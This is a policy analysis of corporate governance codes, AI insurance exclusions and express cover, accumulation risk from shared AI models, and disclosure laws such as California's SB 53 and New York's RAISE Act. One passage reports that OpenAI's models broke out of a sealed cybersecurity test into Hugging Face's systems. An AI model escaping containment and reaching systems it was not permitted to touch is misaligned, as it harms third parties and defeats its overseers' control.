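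Shareholders had known about the gaps for years, so more disclosure would not have made them act sooner. They had reason to be patient, because good results are some evidence that an unusual arrangement works. But when a danger is rare, an unprepared company that has been lucky has the same results as a prepared one, so investors can't judge from past performance whose explanation to believe.

### Flexibility and the pull towards the norm

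Defenders of comply-or-explain codes say they suit unusual companies. A small company may not need every committee, and one whose chairman has just died may need a temporary exception. In 2025 nine of the FRC's 100 companies departed from the norm on audit committees, mostly for a short time while directors changed. A statute could allow for that with a grace period, as Arcot and colleagues point out, so temporary departures alone don't justify a flexible code.

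A stronger argument is that drafters can learn from how companies respond. They can set a standard that most companies do not yet meet, watch how companies cope, and tighten it later. Board reviews developed this way, according to *UK regulator endorses comply or explain* (Hamilton, 2011), which reports the FRC's view that a one-off legal requirement would have been hard to impose before a market in board reviews existed. Fully independent audit committees were also the norm in Britain well before an EU law required just one independent member, according to *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (FRC, 2012). The FRC's chairman said that 94 percent of companies met all of the provisions or all but one or two in 2014 (quoted in Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’*).

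Critics see that high figure as a sign of a problem. If nearly every company complies, either the norm suits nearly all of them, in which case a law would work as well, or companies are complying against their own judgement. The FRC has come to worry about the second possibility. It acknowledged, in guidance reproduced on the accountants' website CAalley, that companies, investors and advisers treat departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better. Shrives and Brennan think improving the explanations matters more than raising compliance.

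Arcot and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each provision whether to make it law. Flexibility is valuable where companies give specific reasons for departing from a provision, and harmful where they depart without explanation. For the rule that a third of the board be outside directors, missing explanations outnumbered specific ones and 98 percent of companies already complied, so little would be lost by making it law. For the senior independent director provision, specific reasons were much more common than missing explanations, which supports leaving the choice open. Comparing the two counts treats every specific reason as a good one and leaves out companies that complied only to avoid an argument.

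Weak enforcement remains the hardest objection to answer. In the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, a former investment manager who once supported comply-or-explain writes that it has passed its "sell-by date". Index funds now hold shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to question any of them. He would replace the choice between complying and explaining with a requirement that every company describe how it applies the code's principles. This would end one-sentence claims of full compliance, but companies would no longer state plainly which provisions they had not followed. Governance reports already contain a lot of general prose, which gives little reason to expect the new descriptions to be more informative.

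MacNeil and Li propose moving the code into company law. By contrast, the Financial Conduct Authority, which writes Britain's listing rules, chose comply-or-explain in September 2026 for the country's new sustainability reporting standards (Wright, 2026, *FCA moves to 'comply or explain' approach for UK sustainability reporting*). The FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. France had already used comply-or-explain for climate reporting by investors in Article 173.

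### When the norm may be wrong

Cadbury's committee could recommend audit committees because many companies already had them and the strengths and weaknesses of such committees were known. Drafters of a code for a new risk have less experience to draw on, and if companies converge on a mistaken norm, they will all make the same mistake.

Suppose 100 companies face a new kind of attack, and each of ten precautions has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If every company adopts the one precaution named in a code, the attack has a 20 percent chance of succeeding against all 100. If ten companies use each precaution, and the precautions work or fail independently, the expected number of victims is still 20, but the chance that the attack succeeds against all 100 is about one in ten million. Everyone can also learn from the survivors which precautions work. If the drafters know enough to choose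 a precaution that works 95 percent of the time, having every company adopt it is better on average, because the expected number of victims falls from 20 to five. A code for a new risk is therefore useful only to the extent that its drafters know more than the companies they advise.

In principle, the right to explain protects against a bad norm, because a company that knows better can depart from it and give the drafters evidence for the next revision. This works only if informed companies depart and say why, but most departures in the studies came with general reasons or none. The safeguard is even weaker for new risks, because a board can't prove that its precaution is better, and investors have no record of losses to check it against. A cautious board will adopt the norm, since it will be blamed less for a failure that everyone else shares. The drafters may then mistake its compliance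 for agreement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same difficulty, since it sets norms before anyone has much experience.

Revision can correct a mistaken norm, but slowly. The last two versions of the British code came out six years apart.

### The declaration on material controls

A different approach is to let the board choose its precautions and have it report whether they work. Provision 29 of the 2024 code does this for risk management. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, the board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. Each board decides which controls over finances, operations, reporting and legal compliance matter most to the company and so count as material. The board should also describe how it reviewed these controls, which ones were not working, and what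 it is doing about those.

Under the 1998 code, directors had to review their internal controls and report that they had done so. A board that had found serious faults could comply by reporting only that it had done the review. Under Provision 29, the board must state the result. A false or careless statement would be easier to hold against the directors after a disaster, so they have a reason to test the controls before making it.

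If the board of the company with the furnace counts the ability to run it by hand as a material control, someone has to find out whether the night shift can do it before the directors sign the declaration. But the board may leave that control off its list, and no outside auditor has to check the list or the declaration. In the United States, by contrast, auditors of larger listed companies must give their own opinion on controls over financial reporting. The declaration covers controls as of the balance sheet date, so a control that failed in March and worked again by December need not be reported as a fault. Shrives and Brennan similarly found companies that corrected a departure from the older codes before the year ended and then did not explain it. Provision 29 is also subject to comply-or-explain, so a board can decline to make the declaration and give its reasons.

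Companies have responded to the new provision before its first deadline. More than half of the FRC's 2025 sample mentioned it, and in 2026, 92 of the 100 companies reported some activity to prepare for it. These are the companies' own accounts, and the activity could be anything from testing equipment to hiring consultants to draft the wording. The reports are still a sign of preparation, which the research on American risk factors doesn't provide because it focuses on text and share prices.

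The Provision 29 declaration could suit a new risk better than a fixed norm does, because nobody has to know the right precaution in advance. The FRC found in 2026 that 95 of the 100 companies mentioned AI in their reports, up from 86 a year earlier, and that 68 considered it within their risk frameworks. A company could have been counted in either figure for writing a single sentence. Under Provision 29, a board that treats a control over its AI systems as material will have to say whether that control works. Companies with calendar financial years will publish their first declarations in 2027.

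## AI insurance in 2025 and 2026: exclusions without a mandate

In 2025, American insurers began asking regulators for permission to exclude losses from artificial intelligence, while other insurers started selling AI cover. No supervisor or rule required them to do either. Their choices give some idea of how insurers respond to a new risk without an affirm-or-exclude rule, which the cyber market could not show. The comparison is imperfect because insurers remember silent cyber and many are deliberately repeating what they did then.

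Most AI losses would still fall under policies that don't mention AI, which is known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 silent cover made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight). According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

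### The standard exclusions

A commercial general liability policy pays when someone outside the insured company sues it for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", such as libel. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which also drafted the year-2000 and virus exclusions, made available three optional endorsements that exclude harm arising out of generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of harm, while CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for goods sold and work completed.

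The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. Trout and colleagues consider this definition fairly measured, while Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls it broad. Its breadth depends largely on the word "responses". Lyons describes a camera system on a production line that wrongly passes thousands of defective units. The system produces no text or images, but an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response.

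W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further with an endorsement that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services that incorporate it. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, report that Berkley has applied such exclusions to policies covering directors' liability, professional errors, and the management of pension and benefit plans. CSIS objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

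More exclusions are coming. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting separate ones for AI agents.

### Permission to exclude and exclusions in force

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and most of the filings use the three standard forms. In April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

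These figures are counts of permissions, so they don't show how many policies carry an exclusion. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase and asked for permission to exclude them, but said it had no current plans to do so. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects insurers to adopt the exclusion forms soon, but says nobody will know how widely until policies come up for renewal.

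The approval rate shows that regulators seldom reject AI exclusions. Insurers that see rivals obtaining the option to exclude AI have good reason to obtain it too, since it costs little and they can use it quickly after a bad year.

CSIS attributes the filings mainly to lawsuits. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, counted a 978 percent increase in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, though from a very small base, because ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022. The losses vary widely in size. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, fraudsters used an AI-generated video to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, and the AI developer Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

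These three cases are a wrong answer, a fraud and a copyright dispute. CSIS attributes them all to a single failure, a system that confidently generates false content, and concludes that any premium is a guess. But insurers have long experience with fraud and copyright, and if they priced the three separately, each range would be narrower.

### The cover on sale

A small group of insurers sells express AI cover, and the products differ in what makes them pay.

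| Seller | What the cover pays for | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | An AI system performing worse than an agreed measure, such as an error rate | Insurer and customer must agree on the measure in advance |
| Armilla (since 2025) | Legal claims over AI errors, false answers and poor performance | At most $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, AIUC (since 2025) | Failures of AI agents | At most $50 million; customer must pass quarterly tests against AIUC's own standard |
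| AXA XL (addition to its cyber policy, since 2024) | Tampered training data, use of material without permission, breaches of the EU's AI law | Only for companies that develop or run their own generative models |
| Coalition (addition to its cyber policy, since late 2025) | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Stolen money may depend on a separate crime policy |

CFC, a British insurer, added explicit AI wording to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March.

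British insurers seem more willing to affirm AI cover, and American insurers more willing to exclude it. Law360 has reported British insurers moving to affirmative wording, and Lloyd's syndicates back Armilla's policies. But some of the contrast comes from how visible the exclusions are. Ordinary American insurers must file their wording with state regulators, so journalists can count the exclusions. British insurers don't need a regulator's approval for their wording, so an exclusion may go unnoticed until a customer receives it. Some American companies, including AIUC and Coalition, also sell AI cover. Chubb, which has filed for AI exclusions, tells buyers that policies vary considerably in how they treat AI losses.

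Nobody outside these companies knows how well the new cover works. Leung and colleagues note that none of the express AI products they examined has a published claims record, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling theirs for less than two years.

### What the measurements measure

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Three people classified each one from public material. They found no public position, or too little evidence of one, for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, insurers affirmed cover in 53 percent, were silent in 28 percent and excluded the threat in 20 percent.

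These figures do not show that affirmative cover is prevailing over exclusions. The researchers counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and they call their affirmative share an upper bound. They also chose which products to include, and 14 of the 26 are new products or endorsements that grant AI cover. Each product counts once, so a policy that a start-up sells to a few hundred firms counts as much as a standard exclusion that any American insurer can adopt.

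The headline result could change if one column were coded differently. Leung and colleagues coded the Insurance Services Office exclusions as removing cover for only three of the 55 threats, and Berkley's broader exclusion as removing cover for 39. They say the Insurance Services Office wording could exclude much more in practice. If it also excluded 39 threats, and the 36 added combinations had previously shown no position, the affirmative share would be 243 of 497, just under half.

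A companion paper, which Leung and colleagues summarise, compared their 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products explicitly covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from a system's training data, although the incident records contained no case of it. Only three explicitly covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Insurers may be offering cover for what they can measure. Companies also have little reason to publicise drift, so incident records would miss much of it.

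Another widely quoted figure comes from a Geneva Association table that sets 14 AI perils against eight kinds of business insurance. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations, about 80 percent, as excluded and presents the table as showing insurers' retreat from AI. However, the table adapts work that the insurance broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed. Many of its gaps also have nothing to do with AI. Directors' liability insurance, for example, does not normally cover a customer's broken leg, whether or not AI caused the injury. The table can help identify which policy might cover a loss, but it can't show whether cover has shrunk.

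*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) also rates generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982, and identifies three as the most serious problems.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI | Among the worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random | No |
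| Maximum loss | A worst case it can afford | Faulty AI-written code could disrupt many services at once | Yes |
| Average loss | Moderate typical claims | Fines and damaged reputations can make ordinary incidents expensive | Yes |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little data and very varied uses, though data should improve | No |
| Information | Knowledge close to the customer's | Insurers struggle to check how customers use and control AI | Yes |
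| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most | No |
| Limits | Cover large enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Lawmakers may dislike cover for harmful or biased content | No |
| Law | Clear legal rules | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | No |

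Summaries of this assessment disagree. CSIS, for example, lists loss frequency among the three failures in one place and average loss in another. Only average loss matches the report. Jia and colleagues call the ratings inherently subjective.

Leung and colleagues are more optimistic about particular threats, and judge that false answers and model drift meet every criterion in a shorter version of Berliner's list. The two assessments are compatible, because Jia and colleagues rated generative AI as a whole, while Leung and colleagues rated single threats under policies with fixed limits. A $25 million limit caps the insurer's loss on a single policy, but the customer still bears anything above it. Leung and colleagues also reason that insurers can price false answers because several already do, which assumes that those prices are adequate.

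The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed Lloyd's firms for their opinions on AI risk in mid-2025 because the market had no claims data. It received 144 responses, 94 percent of them from underwriters. CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* reports that respondents saw the highest potential impact in professional indemnity insurance, which pays when an adviser's mistake costs a client money. Nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues compare this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, and conclude that underwriters may be overconfident. But the surveys measured different things, and a firm can manage a chatbot adequately without any system for governing agents. The association said its report did not address particular policy wordings or exclusions, so the report is not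 evidence of what Lloyd's policies cover.

### A wrong answer under different wordings

Suppose a hardware shop runs an AI agent on its website, using a model rented from a large developer. A customer asks how much weight a ladder will hold. The agent answers 150 kilograms, but the true figure is 100. The ladder breaks, and the injured customer sues the shop for $2 million. The shop has general liability insurance with a $5 million limit.

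The table shows the likely result under each wording, and what would happen if a human clerk had given the wrong figure but the customer's lawsuit blamed the AI agent. Courts might read some of the clauses differently.

| Wording | The agent gave the figure | A clerk gave it, but the lawsuit blames the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Silent general liability policy | Probably covered | Covered |
| Same policy with CG 40 47 | Excluded | Disputable until the shop shows who gave the figure |
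| Same policy with CG 40 48 | Covered, because the clause leaves bodily injury alone | Covered |
| Same policy with Berkley-style wording | Excluded | Excluded on a literal reading |
| Separate AI liability policy | Covered if the policy includes bodily injury | Probably not covered, so the general policy must pay |
| Performance guarantee | Pays only if the agent's overall error rate exceeds the agreed figure | Pays nothing |

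Silent cover serves this customer well. An ordinary policy covers bodily injury and has no wording on AI, so the insurer has fewer grounds to dispute a claim than the cyber insurers had after NotPetya. But nobody at the insurer knows the agent exists, so the insurer hasn't asked how the shop tests it, and the premium doesn't reflect that testing.

Express cover helps only if it matches the loss. If the shop and a guarantor agreed on an error rate of 2 percent and the agent gets 1.5 percent of its answers wrong, the guarantee pays nothing for the ladder claim. A policy written for financial mistakes may also exclude bodily injury. The shop's general policy could then exclude the injury because AI caused it, while its AI policy excludes it because it is an injury. The factory had a similar gap when its property and cyber policies both excluded a fire started by malware.

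Express cover helps with preparation because it gives the insurer a reason to test its customers' AI agents. AIUC tests them every quarter and can refuse to insure one that keeps inventing safety figures. An insurer that uses the CG 40 47 exclusion has no reason to test them. It is still unknown whether AIUC's tests reduce injuries, because there are no claims results to compare.

### Who is left with the loss

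If the shop's insurer has excluded the loss, the shop may try to recover from the company that supplied the model, but standard contracts severely limit the amount. OpenAI's business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and others offer comparable terms. If the shop pays $24,000 a year for the model, it can recover at most $24,000 of the $2 million.

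Several developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims and promise to protect their customers against them, but not against claims of injury, discrimination or defamation. Even large companies often accept these terms, because only a few developers offer the most capable models.

If the shop has assets of $500,000, it can pay those and the $24,000, leaving the injured customer at least $1,476,000 short, before legal costs. The contract's cap binds only the shop, so the customer can still sue the developer directly. But she would generally have to show that the developer was at fault, or that the law treats the model as a defective product. British law mostly treats AI as a service, so a claimant must prove negligence, and there is no settled standard of care, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that CSIS cites. The EU has extended its defective-products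 law to software, but withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

A developer might impose the cap even if its model were excellent, because guaranteeing thousands of business customers against the same fault, however rare, would require enormous capital. The cap is therefore not necessarily a sign of a poor product, contrary to what Grossman's argument about warranties implies.

Small firms are the least able to fill the gap. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Fewer than 40 percent of the smallest firms said they would pay that much more. The association warns that the stated willingness to pay is surprisingly high. Respondents also did not have to commit to buying the cover.

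More worryingly, over 60 percent of medium-sized and large firms in the survey believed their existing insurance already covered generative AI. That may have been true when they answered in early 2025. If their insurers now attach the CG 40 47 exclusion at renewal, some firms will learn about it only when they claim, unless a broker points it out.

AI developers are also short of insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright lawsuit. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurers, but they would still bear any losses those insurers could not pass on to reinsurers.

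Some victims of AI incidents have no contract with anyone involved, so no agreement determines who should pay. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a sealed cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and was not an OpenAI customer. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power to help defend against such attacks. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

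### One model behind thousands of policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of the market in which businesses rent access to large AI models. A faulty update to one model could cause errors at thousands of otherwise unconnected companies. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

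The ladder case shows how such losses could add up. An insurer that sells $2 million of AI cover to each of 1,000 shops using the same model has promised up to $2 billion. A bad update that made all the agents misstate safety limits would probably cost much less, because customers would have to act on the wrong answers and get hurt, and somebody might notice the error first. Agents that move money or change software leave less time to catch a mistake. The accumulation risk depends on both what the agents do and how many companies share a model.

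Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covered the combined losses of many customers from a shared model. They consider this the only threat they studied that is new to insurers, who have met the others in different forms. A reinsurance pool or a catastrophe bond, under which investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, could in principle take the risk. But such a bond needs a trigger that everyone can observe, and neither an outage nor a model's withdrawal closely tracks customers' losses.

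Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers selling AI cover exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including its false answers. This would limit accumulation, but it could also remove the most useful part of the cover. In the ladder case, the insurer would pay if the shop had loaded the wrong product sheet and refuse if the model had ignored the right one. Trout and colleagues concede that these causes are often impossible to tell apart without detailed technical logs, and that without the logs the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the policy to the claim. An insurer could therefore truthfully state that it affirms cover for AI errors while excluding many of them.

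### A deadline for ending silent AI cover

Trout and colleagues want supervisors such as the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Council of Lloyd's to encourage or order insurers to end silent AI cover by a set date. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which sells separate AI cover and could gain customers from each new exclusion. The head of Munich Re's AI insurance business expects "repurchase demand" from policyholders who lose AI cover. The paper's 37 authors also include employees of other insurers, AI developers and universities, but they did not all endorse every claim.

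The best argument for a deadline is that it would help insurers learn about AI risk. Claims caused by AI now go to separate departments for cyber, professional and general liability insurance, and nobody adds them up. If policies dealt with AI explicitly, an insurer could count its exposure to each AI model and compare claims from tested and untested agents. Customers would also know more clearly whether they were covered. But insurers would learn from claims only if they granted cover.

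CSIS also proposes a deadline, but it would have insurers declare for each kind of policy whether they cover AI expressly, cover it silently or exclude it. An insurer could apparently comply by declaring its cover silent. That would make the proposal closer to a disclosure mandate than to the Lloyd's rule, which required new wording. Supervisors would learn where the gaps are, but insurers would not have to choose immediately between covering AI and excluding it. Customers would at least know that their cover was uncertain.

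No supervisor appears to have adopted either version. American insurance regulators issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, but it covers insurers' own use of AI, not what their policies cover.

One objection is that AI is harder to define than a cyber event. The standard definition covers both a program that drafts an advertisement and an agent that can pay invoices, which Trout and colleagues think insurers may need to distinguish. A definition broad enough to last will also cover ordinary activities. Nearly all the firms in the Geneva Association's survey already use generative AI, so an insurer that excludes claims involving "any use" of AI could dispute claims arising from a large share of what its customers do.

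Causation is also harder to trace with AI. Leung and colleagues explain that the question in silent cyber cases is usually whether a cyber event lies inside some other loss. With AI, a court may have to decide whether the system caused the loss, was a tool that someone misused, was the product that failed, or was only in the background. If a manager relies on an AI summary and fires the wrong person, all four descriptions are arguable. A clause covering "AI losses" leaves that dispute as open as a clause excluding them. The dispute matters less when the same insurer covers the loss either way, which is one advantage of silent cover under a broad policy.

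The best-supported objection to a deadline is that it may lock in exclusions. Insurers can already copy CG 40 47, and most states have shown they will approve such forms. No equally standard wording grants cover. Lloyd's underwriters were in much the same position in 2019, and most property insurers chose exclusions. CSIS accepts that a deadline would produce some new exclusions but expects buyers to demand cover once they can see the gaps. That happened only partly in cyber insurance, where physical damage remained hard to insure and many small firms bought no cover.

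Defenders of a deadline can argue that it would add few exclusions, and would make their date predictable, if nearly every insurer would attach one at its next renewal anyway. The filings don't establish that, because insurers such as AIG have obtained permission to use exclusions without using them, and a deadline would force those insurers to choose. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, by Abraham and Sharkey, provides another reason to wait. It argues that fears about AI's insurability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted" and points out that existing policies are already paying some AI claims. If that is correct, a deadline now would end working cover before separate policies are large enough to replace it.

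Before setting a deadline, a supervisor could reduce this risk by having industry bodies publish standard wording that grants AI cover. Trout and colleagues also want such wording, but they don't make the deadline depend on it. The ambiguity and accumulation problems would remain even with standard wording in place.

### Other ways to get AI losses covered

One of CSIS's four recommendations, which includes the deadline, asks state insurance regulators to form a working group with federal agencies before more exclusions become standard. The group would advise on how broad an AI exclusion should be and compile a national map of the gaps, which nobody has, although each state holds its own filings. Regulators could act on the advice through their existing power to approve wording, for example by rejecting clauses that depend on an allegation or requiring insurers to restore cover for bodily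 injury. This looks like the easiest way to help the ladder customer, but an insurer facing a narrower exclusion can raise its price or turn the shop away, as California's home insurers did after the Northridge earthquake.

CSIS proposes first building a federal database of AI incidents. Companies could report minor incidents anonymously, as American pilots do for near misses, in exchange for some legal protection, but the law would require them to report severe incidents in fields such as health care. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance can regulate AI, also want regulators to require standardised incident data. Such data would reduce ambiguity, which led actuaries to quote higher premiums in the experiments described earlier. But AI changes quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so last year's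 incidents may involve systems that no longer exist. They propose supplementing incident records with new tests of each customer's system.

CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against published standards, which would help insurers see what customers are doing. Connecticut has passed a law for a voluntary trial starting in July 2027, in which a successful check would count as evidence in a lawsuit. The licensing idea comes from the nonprofit Fathom, which paid for the CSIS study. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the checkers would be more independent than the rating agencies were, because they would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check.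 A developer could still choose the most lenient licensed checker. An insurer that loses money when a check is wrong has a stronger reason to reject a lenient checker, if it is willing to offer cover at all.

None of this solves accumulation. To address it, CSIS suggests a layered government backstop in which private insurers would pay first, then a pool funded by the industry, and finally the government. Trout and colleagues have sketched figures of roughly $500 million for the private layer and low tens of billions of dollars for the pool. The model is the American law on nuclear accidents, under which reactor operators share the cost of a large accident after it happens. CSIS prefers this model to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which insurers pay nothing in advance for government coverage.

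CSIS acknowledges a weakness in the nuclear comparison. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, while a single AI model may run inside millions of business processes. Congress would have to define in advance what counts as one AI disaster, or the courts would spend years deciding the question, as they did with the war exclusion after NotPetya.

CSIS understates the cost of a backstop when it adds that one would cost nothing if the optimists were right and it never paid out. A government promise to cover the worst losses has value from the day it is made, and developers and insurers who rely on it may take less care or hold less capital. Charging them for the promise, as the California Earthquake Authority charges its customers the full cost of its cover, would reduce that problem but deter some buyers.

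China has taken a more direct approach. In March 2026 four government agencies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a coordinated national reserve system. The state-controlled insurer PICC was already testing cover for companies whose AI-generated content infringes copyright or harms someone's reputation. A government that owns an insurer can have it offer cover before private companies find it profitable. But the state bears the loss if premiums prove too low, and the insurer has less reason than a private one to refuse careless customers.

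## Laws that require companies to state a position on AI risk

Some laws already make companies take positions on AI risk, though no supervisor has yet made insurers state whether their policies cover AI losses. Companies listed in the United States must warn investors if AI is a material risk. California requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union requires those developers to reduce the risks as well as describe them.

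### AI in annual reports

The SEC's rule on risk factors requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares risky. The rule does not mention AI, so each company decides whether AI is one of those factors.

The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 percent of the companies in that index named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. They mentioned damage to their reputation most often (38 percent), followed by cybersecurity (20 percent). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers smaller companies too. In more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, the share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024.

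The rule on risk factors did not change in those years, so a new mandate cannot explain the rise. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If a company leaves out a risk that its rivals mention and the risk materialises, shareholders can use the omission against it in court.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks, and that many passages were generic or described no precautions. Suppose the hardware shop whose AI agent overstated a ladder's strength belongs to a listed chain. The chain can write that its use of AI "may produce inaccurate results", which is true of every company that uses AI. A specific passage would give the number of safety questions the agent answered last year, the share it got wrong in tests, and whether the chain's insurer had excluded claims over wrong answers.

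Even a specific passage would be about the chain's losses. A $2 million injury claim is not material to a company with $10 billion in sales, so the chain could leave out the ladder and still comply.

The SEC has so far acted against companies that exaggerate their AI. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations. The committee's advice does not bind the SEC, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that existing rules could deal with AI.

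### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

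A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the use of outside testers, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the risks of using a model inside the company.

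According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore choose thresholds so high that no model would reach them.

But the developer must then follow its own framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document or report an incident, or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

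This arrangement penalises ambitious promises. Suppose one developer promises 30 days of outside testing before every release, and another promises outside testing "where appropriate". Both release a model after ten days of testing. The first has broken its framework and may owe $1 million, while the second has probably complied. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the state cannot reject the justification.

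California chose this approach because it did not know enough to set standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, recommended that the state "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that acting early may entrench bad policies while waiting leaves people exposed, and that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The public has seen little of that evidence because incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are confidential, and the state's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027.

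### New York's amended act

New York first passed a stronger law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the governor signed in December 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing models that posed a risk of critical harm (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The amended act repealed that version and copied most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of ten topics (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

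It is stricter than California's law. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so, so companies can't gain time by deciding slowly, as they can under the SEC's cyber rule. A second violation can cost $3 million.

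New York is also stricter with companies that don't disclose. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers, will run the system. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November it opened registration, and the Attorney General set up an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

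### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, so a provider cannot comply by publishing a statement that it does nothing. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

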